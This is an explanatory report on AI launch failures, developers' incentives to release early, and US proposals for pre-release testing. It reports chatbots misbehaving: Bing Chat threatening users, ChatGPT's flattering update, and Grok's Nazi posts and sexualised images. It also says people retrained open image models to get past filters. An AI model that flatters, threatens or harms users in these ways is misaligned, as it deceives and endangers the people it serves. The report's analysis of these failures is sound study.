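*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how people used Stability AI's image model to make sexual images of real people. The company had trained the model on web images that included pornography and some child abuse material, and supplied a filter that users could switch off. In September 2022, a technique called DreamBooth let users train the model to reproduce a person's face from three to five photographs. Others retrained the model on pornography and built simple apps that used it. Soon somebody with no technical skill could make a fake nude of a classmate in minutes.

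Nobody knows how many people this has harmed. The research company Graphika found that 34 services that made such images had 24 million visitors in one month of 2023, though some of these services may not have used Stable Diffusion. Even if a website removes a picture at a victim's request, the victim cannot remove the copies on strangers' computers or the model that made it.

Stability AI tried a better fix than a filter. For Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, it removed sexual images from the training data. Users complained, and the company appears to have gone back to training on such images for its next model, SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues counted the modified versions of each model on Civitai, a website where people share them:

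| | Stable Diffusion 1 | Stable Diffusion 2 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First released | August 2022 | November 2022 | July 2023 |
| Sexual images in the training data | Yes | Mostly removed | Apparently yes |
| Modified versions for sexual images | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual versions for every 100 others | 49 | 20 | 69 |

Most of the fall from 37,075 to 186 reflects how unpopular Stable Diffusion 2 was for every purpose, so it overstates the effect of the filtering. The ratios imply that the model had only about 930 non-sexual versions, compared with roughly 76,000 for its predecessor. The fall from 49 to 20 sexual versions per 100 non-sexual ones is a fairer measure of the effect on the mix of uses. It may understate the filtering's effect, since some people abandoned the model because it was bad at sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design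 may also have played a part.

Releasing the filtered model did not affect existing copies of the old one. Civitai came closest to a recall in May 2025, when it banned models designed to imitate real people. Users soon copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

Stability AI could have foreseen much of this. When OpenAI released its image generator, DALL-E 2, four months earlier, it kept the weights private, removed sexual images from the training data, and blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names. Researchers later got around some of these protections, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of real people on a large scale. Testing Stable Diffusion as released would still have understated the danger, because DreamBooth appeared a month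 later. A developer that publishes weights has to test how other people could modify the model to cause harm.

Developers of video generators have mostly failed to learn from this. Kamachee and colleagues looked at ten popular open-weight video models. They could find any mention of removing sexual material from the training data for only two models, and any tests for sexual content for only two. No developer reported testing a model after somebody had retrained it to produce sexual content. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

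### Three older launches

Companies were launching chatbots and hurriedly withdrawing or restricting them well before ChatGPT's flattering update.

| | Microsoft's Tay, March 2016 | Meta's Galactica, November 2022 | Microsoft's Bing Chat, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | Users got it to post racist abuse on Twitter | It wrote convincing but false scientific text | It threatened users and told a journalist that it loved him |
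| Reach | Tens of thousands of public posts | Unknown; anyone could try the demonstration | A preview with over a million people on its waiting list |
| First fix | Taken offline within a day | Demonstration closed after three days | Conversations limited to five turns within about ten days |
| Could the harm be undone? | Partly; screenshots remained | Partly; people had already downloaded the weights | Mostly; few people suffered lasting harm |
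| Would a test have found it? | Yes, with hostile testers | Yes; Meta's own paper warned of invented facts | Yes, with longer conversations |

Grok's failure in July 2025 closely resembled Tay's nine years earlier. Both companies let a chatbot imitate hostile strangers in public, and neither seemed to have expected it to. Bing Chat went wrong in long conversations, and in 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's protections could degrade in long conversations too. Iterative deployment depends on lessons carrying over from one model to the next, but other developers repeated these mistakes even though the earlier failures were widely reported.

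### Faults the public found, and faults already known

Public use revealed fewer new faults than advocates of early release would expect. In the recent cases, there had usually been some warning of the danger before launch, from an employee, a rival or an earlier product. Public use then proved that the harm was happening and caused enough anger to bring about action.

OpenAI did learn some things after launch that would have been hard to learn in a laboratory. It found that more people than it had realised had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It also worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. The researchers had suspected that the new humanlike voice might harm people's wellbeing, but found that it made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT most fared worst. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed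 them, since lonely or unwell people may use a chatbot more. The study is the best example in these cases of learning from real use, and it was planned and used volunteers.

How fast a company fixed a fault depended partly on whether it could go back to something that had worked before. OpenAI could return to GG, xAI could delete a few instructions, and Microsoft and Meta could switch off their experiments, all without inventing a new safeguard.

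Whether users wanted the faulty behaviour also seems to have affected how quickly developers fixed it. Almost nobody wanted Grok's Nazi posts, and xAI stopped them within a day. HH annoyed ChatGPT's most vocal users, so OpenAI withdrew it quickly, while the milder flattery of GG stayed for months. Teenagers liked Character.AI. X's head of product boasted of record engagement during the days when Grok was producing sexualised images, although he didn't mention the images. Users also abandoned the one version of Stable Diffusion that was poor at pornography. These are only a handful of cases, and the companies had other reasons for delay, but they are a worrying sign for anyone who relies on post-launch fixes, because a developer that can repair a fault within hours may still lose customers by doing so.

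### The launches and victims that are missing

These cases are all known because something went publicly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often early release fails. OpenAI withdrew only one of its five major updates to GPT-4o. Nobody has a complete list of launches across the industry, so the failure rate is unknown; eight scandals would be a terrible record for 40 launches but might be a good one for 4,000.

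Missed warnings also look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. The testers who disliked HH were right, but OpenAI has not disclosed how often its testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. Ignoring their unease about HH was a serious mistake if such false alarms were rare, but managers could have learned very little from it if they happened with every launch. Stability AI's critics may likewise have predicted other disasters that never came.

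Other harms are missing because nobody reported them. Researchers could easily count the images Grok posted publicly, but they can't sample what people made privately in the app. Someone who slowly loses touch with reality while talking to a chatbot may never tell a journalist, a lawyer or the developer. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI for fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is are limited.

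Even a sharp rise in reports is hard to interpret. Reports involving generative AI to the main American hotline for child sexual exploitation rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Some of that increase must reflect more abuse, but some may reflect companies looking harder. OpenAI had no count of users in distress in early 2025 because it wasn't searching for them, and a developer that never searches can keep reporting a clean record.

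## How size and reputation change a developer's choice

Several of the companies in those cases had a famous name to protect and plenty of money for testing, but they still launched faulty products. Their launches count against the common argument that a large developer will fix more before launch because it has more to lose. Google is a good test because its managers made this argument to their own staff, then reversed course within two months.

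### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had already built a similar language model, LaMDA, when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At a company-wide meeting that December, employees worried that Google was falling behind (9to5Google, 2022). Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that the company faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong answers and so was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" (CNBC, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*). Gizmodo reports that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also warned that Google's mistakes could hurt it more than a start-up's would.

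Google had a sensible reason to wait. People use its search engine to check whether something is true, so a Google chatbot that invented facts could damage the company's main product. OpenAI didn't have a search engine, so it didn't face this risk.

Google nonetheless announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented one in its search engine, Bing. An advertisement for Bard included an answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had taken one with another telescope in 2004, which Google's staff could have found out with a web search. When news of the mistake spread on 8 February, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8%, reducing the company's value by about $100 billion.

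That figure probably overstates the cost of one wrong answer, though people often cite it that way. Investors had also just seen Microsoft threaten Google's search business, and nobody can tell from a single day's trading how much each worry mattered. The shares were back above their earlier price by mid-May, although Bard still gave false answers.

Google had opened Bard to the public in March with the fault Dean had cited as a reason for caution. Mollman (2023) reports that staff questioned Pichai about Bard that month, after a demo the article calls "demoralizing". In April, an interviewer asked Pichai about Bard's made-up answers, or hallucinations. Murray (2023) quotes him replying that hallucinations were expected, that all models had them, and that nobody in the field had solved the problem. Google had added a button that let users check Bard's answers with an ordinary search.

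Google's next embarrassment came in February 2024, after it had added image generation to Bard and renamed it Gemini. When users requested pictures of German soldiers from 1943, Gemini sometimes showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google had tuned it to show people of varied backgrounds but had not accounted for requests where that made no sense. On 22 February, about three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, and it only began restoring the ability in late August. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4% the following Monday and recovered within a month.

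A few dozen requests for historical scenes would have revealed this fault before launch. Concern for its reputation did not lead Google to run that test, or at least not to act on it, but it probably helped prompt a quick and drastic fix after launch. The damage a fault does to a company's reputation can be a poor guide to how much it hurts people. The images mostly embarrassed Google and did little lasting harm to anyone else, while X responded more slowly and less completely when Grok was generating undressed images of real women and children.

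In December 2024, Pichai told employees at a strategy meeting that they needed to "move faster as a company" (Ma, 2024, *Google CEO urges employees to move faster and 'stay scrappy'*). Two years earlier, Google's managers had explained why the company couldn't behave like a start-up.

ChatGPT had changed Google's position, even though Google was still as large and famous as before. Waiting now meant losing users to a rival, and the public had shown that it would tolerate many wrong answers from a chatbot, so each one threatened Google's reputation less than Dean had feared.

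### Patching for a thousand customers or a hundred million

Economists have studied a similar choice in ordinary software. *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), by Ashish Arora, Jonathan Caulkins and Rahul Telang, models a company that can release a product early with bugs in it and pay to repair them later. The paper finds that a larger market gives the company more reason to release early and repair later, because writing a patch costs about the same however many people install it. A car maker has to pay to repair every faulty car, so it doesn't benefit from size in this way.

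A much simpler calculation than theirs shows the effect. Suppose a product has *N* customers. Getting it early is worth *b* to each of them, the bug costs each of them *h* before the patch arrives, and the patch costs *K* to write. If the company gains when its customers do, early release pays when

*N* × (*b* − *h*) > *K*, or *b* − *h* > *K*/*N*

Suppose the patch costs $1 million. Tern has 2,000 users, so it should release early only if the benefit to each user exceeds the cost of the bug to them by at least $500. For Harrow, with 200 million users, the benefit needs to exceed the cost by only half a cent per user.

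So a large developer has a reason other than carelessness to launch sooner, and having a rival gives it another. In the 2003 version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang also modelled two competing companies and found that the one offering customers more value always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product starts out with more bugs, but customers get it sooner and the company invests more in fixing it. This fits Google's behaviour before and after ChatGPT rather well.

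Hosting the software doesn't reverse the result, even though a company that runs its product on its own computers, as most AI developers do, bears more of the cost when something breaks. *Patching the Cloud*, which extends the earlier model to such companies, finds that they should release sooner and with more defects than companies whose customers run the software themselves, and should patch a smaller share of those defects.

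Another result in the 2006 paper gives some support to the case for early release. A software monopolist is too cautious, releasing its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society.

These results are about bugs that a patch can fix, so they apply better to clumsy answers than to a stolen hospital database. In the simple formula, if a fault harms each customer more than early access benefits them, *b* − *h* is negative and extra customers make an early launch worse. Because *h* covers only customers, if Harrow's model helps somebody attack a hospital that has never used it, the hospital's losses are left out unless a court or public anger makes Harrow pay for them.

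### Firms that can't pay for the damage

A court can make a company pay only what it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) shows that someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because they can't lose more than that. A person or firm in this position is judgment-proof.

In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care increases, and *ℓ* is the loss if the accident happens. The best level of care for society makes the total of care and expected harm as small as possible:

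minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *ℓ*

Now suppose that the firm has assets *y*, which are smaller than *ℓ*, and must pay for any harm it causes, whether or not it was careful. If it cares only about its average return, it will instead

minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*

Each extra dollar a firm spends on care saves the firm less than it saves everyone else, so the firm spends too little. Shavell proves that care rises with a firm's assets and that a firm with few enough assets takes no care.

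The problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it failed to take proper care. Taking proper care then removes the risk of having to pay, instead of just reducing it. Some firms that couldn't cover the full loss will therefore still take proper care, though the poorest won't.

Judgment-proof firms also take on projects they should not. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Such firms have less reason to buy insurance, too. If someone with $30,000 insured against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

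This theory compares a firm's assets with the harm it could do, so it can apply to large companies as well as small ones. Shavell notes that a drug with bad side effects, or an explosion, could exhaust the assets of even a large enterprise. Harrow has revenue of $8 billion a year, but neither it nor Tern could pay for the hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that OpenAI counts as severe.

### A good name as a bond

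A company may have more to lose than its assets. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) ask when a firm will keep a promise about quality that no court enforces. They assume that managers care only about money and that if a firm cheats one customer, all the others find out and leave.

Even then, the firm will keep its promise only if the future profits it would lose by cheating are worth more today than what it would gain by cheating once. A firm that only just covers its costs has no such profits to lose. Suppose a good name earns a firm an extra $10 million a year. At an interest rate of 5%, that income is worth $200 million today, which is what the firm would lose if customers caught it cheating.

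Size can strengthen this bond. Klein and Leffler point out that when information spreads imperfectly, a large firm's customers are more likely to have friends who also buy from it, so news of bad quality reaches other buyers faster. They also show that competition can weaken the bond, because a price war removes the extra profit that makes a good reputation worth keeping.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculates how much extra profit honesty needs. Let *c*(*q*) be the cost of making a product of quality *q*, *c*(*q*₀) the cost of the worst product anyone may sell, and *r* the interest rate. If customers learn the truth after one purchase, the price has to be

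*p*(*q*) = *c*(*q*) + *r* × (*c*(*q*) − *c*(*q*₀))

If customers fail to notice the quality with probability *γ*, then *r*/(1 − *γ*) replaces *r*. Suppose a safe product costs $10 more to make than the worst one and the interest rate *r* is 5%. The firm needs an extra 50 cents per sale to stay honest if customers always notice the difference, but $5 if they miss it nine times in ten.

Buyers struggle to detect some qualities of a product even after purchase, and Shapiro's own example is a safety feature. This makes reputation a less reliable way to make AI safe. Harrow's customers can tell within minutes if its model writes badly, but they can't learn from their own conversations whether it would help one stranger in a million break into a hospital. They may also enjoy some faults, as many users enjoyed ChatGPT's flattery.

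The theory also fits new companies poorly. It assumes that a company selling a poor product is trading its good reputation for profit, but a start-up may launch early to gain a reputation. Few people outside the technology industry had heard of OpenAI before ChatGPT, which made the company famous even though the chatbot often got things wrong.

### A launch decision in numbers

This example uses invented figures to combine liability, brand value and delay. A start-up and a large firm each find a fault that has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm to other people. Fixing it before launch would reduce the chance to 2%, preventing $80 million of harm on average. The start-up has $50 million in assets. If the harm occurred, the large firm could pay the whole $1 billion and would also lose $2 billion in brand value.

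| | Start-up | Large firm | Large firm after a rival launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation it would pay | $50 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Brand value it would lose | None | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| What the fix saves it on average (8% of the total) | $4 million | $240 million | $240 million |
| Cost of delay | $10 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| Decision | Launches | Waits | Launches |

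The start-up launches even though a delay costing $10 million would spare other people $80 million of harm. Waiting would be in its financial interest only if it had more than $125 million in assets. As Shavell points out, a negligence rule that cleared it of all liability if it made the fix would lower that threshold, in this case to $100 million.

The large firm waits because of its brand. Waiting would save it only $80 million in compensation, less than the $100 million the delay costs. The firm may even be too careful from society's point of view, since it gives up $100 million to prevent $80 million of harm. But if most of that $100 million is sales that go to another company, the public loses much less than the firm does.

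After the rival launches, the large firm would wait only if the accident threatened more than $2.75 billion of brand value. But a rival's launch may reduce that threat, as ChatGPT's success seems to have done for Google. If customers come to expect such faults and the firm stands to lose only $200 million of brand value, the fix saves it $96 million. That is less than even the original cost of delay, so the firm launches without waiting. It also launches early if it thinks it can avoid the blame. If there is a one-in-three chance that anyone traces the harm to its model, the fix saves it $80 million instead of $240 million.

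The large firm's advantage shrinks again when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose the harm would be $500 billion instead of $1 billion, and would cost the firm everything it has, worth $50 billion including its brand. The fix then prevents $40 billion of harm on average but saves the firm only $4 billion. The firm bears a tenth of the harm, so it has much the same problem as the start-up, which bears a twentieth in the original example.

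All this assumes that managers decide by calculation. Some care about safety for its own sake, and others underestimate the danger, so two firms with the same figures may choose differently.

### Ratings of large and small developers

Independent ratings only weakly support the idea that size and reputation matter most. If they did, large, well-known developers should get the best ratings.

Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers out of 100 for transparency in 2025. IBM came first with 95, and IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78. Writer and AI21 Labs are far smaller than Google, Amazon or Meta, which were in a middle group averaging 36. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency, rather than a pressure that affects them all.

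The top three all sell mainly to other businesses, which fits an explanation based on reputation better than one based on size. A bank choosing a model can demand documents, employ people to read them, and take a large contract elsewhere, while someone using a free chatbot does none of these things. But transparency doesn't guarantee safety, since a company can openly describe a poor product.

The second rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), measures safety more directly. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous abilities, harm already done, and protection for whistleblowers. The last column shows which companies had published a framework for managing severe risks.

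| Developer | Owner | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Independent | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | Meta | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | Independent | 0.88 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | SpaceX | 0.65 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Independent | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Independent | 0.33 | No |

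The developers that belong to Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba average 1.40, and the other six average 1.21. Counting xAI in the first group, because SpaceX owns it, reverses the order. With only nine companies, neither gap means much. Belonging to a giant company doesn't seem to make a developer much safer by this measure.

The capability of a developer's models may matter more than the size of the company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the most capable models and have the highest safety scores. They have more dangerous abilities to test for and more money to pay for the tests. xAI also had money and a very well-known owner, but the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Alibaba, one of the world's largest technology companies, scored almost the same as the much smaller Z.ai.

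The index relies mostly on what companies publish, so a company that does safety work without publishing it can be graded as negligent. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, although it left the grading to outside experts.

Changes over time are harder to explain by size. Wan and colleagues followed six developers from 2023 to 2025. Meta and OpenAI began first and second in that group and ended last and second-last, although neither became smaller or less famous. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 to 66. The average score for all the companies assessed fell from 58 to 40 in the final year, partly because of new questions and new companies.

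Both projects try to use reputation to improve behaviour. The Future of Life Institute describes its aim as "reputational pressure" against commercial incentives. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report on a meeting of more than 45 experts and conclude that reputational risk is often a key reason to adopt safety measures where regulation is missing or unsettled. This conclusion rests on informed judgment rather than measurement. It is also compatible with the low scores, since reputational risk could be the main reason developers adopt safety measures and still have only a weak effect.

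### When rivals set the terms

The 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made their promises depend on what competitors did. One reviewer summarised this position as "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observes that this voluntary system was weakening before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

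The last column of the launch example predicts this. These four companies have some of the strongest brands in AI, yet they still wanted permission to respond if a rival went ahead. The Future of Life Institute quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, as saying that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

That claim is too sweeping to fit what happened after 3 June 2026, the cutoff for the index's evidence. OpenAI delayed Astra, and Anthropic paused its general releases without waiting for its competitors to do the same. Both companies gave up something valuable to be cautious when the race was at its most intense. A developer has more to lose by waiting once a rival launches, but its managers still decide whether to wait.

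Share prices don't clearly show whether investors reward safety. Alphabet's shares recovered quickly from both falls, without any proof that its products had become safer. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its pause. Three episodes are too few to establish what a safety failure costs a developer, but they suggest that a one-day fall overstates the lasting damage. A manager who remembers how quickly Alphabet recovered may worry less about the next mistake.

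Ratings haven't had much visible effect on xAI. It came fourth out of eight in the previous edition of the index (Fortune, 2025). After the scandal over Grok's images, it came seventh out of nine, with a failing grade for current harms. It also declined, for the first time, to answer the institute's survey. Bad publicity may improve only companies that still care about looking responsible.

### Two conclusions about small developers

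Some people conclude that small developers should be free to experiment, because a fault in a product with 2,000 users can't hurt many people. OpenAI reasoned similarly in 2024, when it did not expect developers of much cheaper models to assess them for catastrophic risk. New companies also have no established brand to rely on and may need to launch early to survive.

Suppose the start-up's fault could do at most $5 million of damage, and the company could pay for all of it. Fixing the fault before launch would prevent only $400,000 of harm on average, and the delay would cost $10 million. When the possible harm is this small, launching first is the right choice for the public as well as for the company.

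Others conclude that small developers need firmer rules because they have less to lose. This follows from Shavell's model whenever the possible harm is larger than the firm's assets. Tern has only 2,000 users, but if one of them uses its model to attack a hospital, the victims will be people who have never heard of Tern, and its $3 million in revenue will cover little of the harm. Marmot's harm does grow with its number of users, but it has 30 million users and only 25 employees, and Character.AI was in a similar position.

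So the first conclusion applies to a small company with a weak or narrow product, and the second to one whose product is dangerous or very popular. You can't tell which kind a company is from its number of employees, so lawmakers who exempt small firms to spare them the cost of compliance may exempt some of the companies with the least reason to be careful.

Shavell considers several ways to make judgment-proof firms take more care, and all of them have drawbacks. Requiring a minimum level of assets would keep out reckless firms, but also careful ones that could afford the average harm they cause but not the worst case. In one example, a chemical plant could cause losses of up to several million dollars, but the expected loss is only about $100,000 because an accident is unlikely. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would shut out some owners who would be willing to pay the $100,000.

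Compulsory insurance avoids that problem because the premium reflects average harm. It works well if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and charge accordingly. If it can't, a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take any care, and the rule makes things worse. An insurer can check whether a factory has sprinklers, but would find it much harder to judge whether Tern's tests would catch a rare fault. Shavell (2005) notes that requiring assets or insurance also makes victims more likely to receive compensation.

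A government can also regulate safety directly, which helps even when a firm has nothing to lose, provided the regulator knows what to require. Or it can extend liability to a richer company that has some control over the risk. If Harrow shared liability for harm done through Marmot's app, it would have a reason to find out who Marmot's users are and to require tests of conversations with teenagers before supplying the model. But it might also refuse to supply small companies at all, including harmless ones.

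## Whether governments should require testing before release

A government that regulates AI directly has to decide how much power it wants over a launch. Politicians and companies in the United States have proposed many versions of "mandatory testing", and between them they mean at least five different powers:

1. **Disclosure.** The developer must report the results of its own tests.
2. **Access.** The developer must let the government use the model before launch, or hand over its weights.
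3. **Evaluation.** The government, or an assessor it trusts, runs its own tests.
4. **Recommendation.** The tester proposes fixes, which the developer may reject.
5. **Refusal.** An authority can stop the launch. The strictest version is release approval, under which a developer may not launch a model until an authority permits it.

Suppose Harrow's new model can help a novice break into a hospital. If the law requires only disclosure, officials will learn about the danger only if Harrow tested for it. Giving officials access to the model lets them check for themselves, but someone still has to run the tests. If officials can only make a recommendation, it protects the hospital only if Harrow follows it. The power to refuse release protects the hospital even if Harrow disagrees, but it also lets a mistaken or biased official hold back a safe model.

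### Where the federal proposals stand

The US Congress had passed none of the bills below by 5 December 2026. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would rely mainly on disclosure and private assessors, while the Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would give the National Security Agency (NSA) early access to models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two newer bills, MONITOR and SAFE, that would let the government refuse a release.

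| Proposal | Strongest power | Wait before launch | Evaluator | Power to block | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Recommendation | No fixed period | CAISI | None | In use, voluntary |
| Executive Order 14409 | Evaluation | Up to 30 days | Federal government | None | In force, voluntary |
| White House Accord | Evaluation | None | Auditors hired by the companies | None | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December, standards by 31 January |
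| OpenAI's blueprint | Recommendation | A deadline that Congress would set | CAISI | None | Company proposal |
| Secure AI Act (Warner) | Recommendation | 21 days | NSA | None, but fines for withholding access | Sent to a Senate committee in July |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act (Warner) | Access | 45 days | New AI Safety Board | Unclear | Blocked on 29 September |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley) | Evaluation | No fixed period | Department of Energy | Fines for not complying | Sent to a Senate committee in 2025 |
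| FRONTIER Act | Refusal, in emergencies | None | Licensed private assessors | Yes, if a catastrophe is imminent | Introduced in July, since revised |
| Senate draft (Cruz, Klobuchar, Thune) | Refusal | Unsettled | Disputed | Yes | Talks stalled in September |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Refusal | Until approved | Independent assessors | Yes | New bill |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Refusal | Until tested | Government staff inside companies | Yes | Discussion draft |

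Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Hashim and colleagues note that Democrats will then control Congress and so decide which bills get a vote.

### Tests that developers agree to

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, already tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first of these with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CAISI's testing found flaws in ChatGPT agent that OpenAI fixed within one business day. But CAISI cannot legally require developers to share their models.

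President Trump's Executive Order 14409, from early June 2026, also relies on voluntary testing. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (King & Spalding, 2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that developers may offer their models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before a planned release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework for these tests by its August deadline, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. The tests measure hacking ability, so a developer could complete them without learning whether its model can help someone make a pathogen.

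The word "voluntary" may understate the government's influence. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 in June at the administration's request. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If so, American developers already face something close to refusal, but no law defines the grounds for refusal or gives them a right to appeal.

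The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September, is another set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so an auditor who starts on time will have to begin without knowing what standards the companies must meet.

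### Senator Warner's two bills

Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, sponsors both the Secure AI Act and the AI Risk Management and Security Act. The two bills have similar aims but different waiting periods and different bodies in charge.

Under the Secure AI Act, a developer would have to give an NSA centre access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before launch. The NSA would test the model and send the developer guidance, which the developer could ignore. Companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, could use a secure test-bed to see what the model might do to their systems. These companies would get a short version of the "defender's window" even if the NSA found nothing.

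A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, would decide which abilities make a model dangerous enough to require testing. Its members would include officials, independent experts and people who work for AI developers. Including developers' employees would give the board knowledge it would otherwise lack, but it would also let the industry help decide who must submit a model. The bill tries to limit this influence by barring members from votes that would directly benefit them or their employers.

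The bill would require developers to hand over a model for NSA testing before launch, but King & Spalding points out that they could launch after 21 days even if the NSA had not finished. The bill also has no process for settling a disagreement about the results.

A developer that launched without giving access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. Each day's minimum fine equals about 12 days' revenue for Tern but less than half a percent of one day's revenue for Harrow. Harrow might be fined much more, but the minimum would hardly deter a large company.

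Before enforcing the rule, the Attorney General would have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and provide access. This makes sense for a hosted model, because the developer can reverse the launch. The bill gives the same seven days to a developer that has published its model's weights. That developer could technically withdraw the model by taking down the download page, but it could do nothing about the copies people had already made.

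Warner's other bill would give a new AI Safety Board 45 days' access. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent on 29 September, and that Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected. One objection defeats such a request, so the objection is little evidence of how the whole Senate would vote. According to PolicySoup's *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents* (2026), the Senate sent the Secure AI Act in July to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz also chairs. Both of Warner's bills have therefore depended on Cruz, who was negotiating a bill of his own.

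### Bills that could stop a launch

Cruz was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

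The negotiators had not settled who would run the tests or how much power the government would have. On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. In early December, Hashim and colleagues did not include the draft among the three serious bills they saw under consideration.

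The FRONTIER Act has changed a good deal from the June draft it grew out of, the Great American AI Act, by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026) notes that the draft would have given CAISI a permanent basis in law, and the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) names CAISI as the draft's lead administrator. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act instead gives the main role to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

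Under the July text, a developer could publish its safety report on the day it launched a model, so there would be no waiting period. The largest developers would have to hire private assessors licensed by the government, who would report at least every six months. An assessor who found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order by showing that the danger remained. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day and, if deliberate, up to ten years in prison. This power is stronger than anything in Warner's Secure AI Act, but it is for emergencies, and someone has to notice the danger first. An assessor who visits every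 six months may not see a new model until the public is already using it.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three serious bills, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan is still talking to him.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make approval the normal route to market, with independent organisations doing the checking. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argued for a law that would put independent monitors inside every AI company, instead of only those that volunteer.

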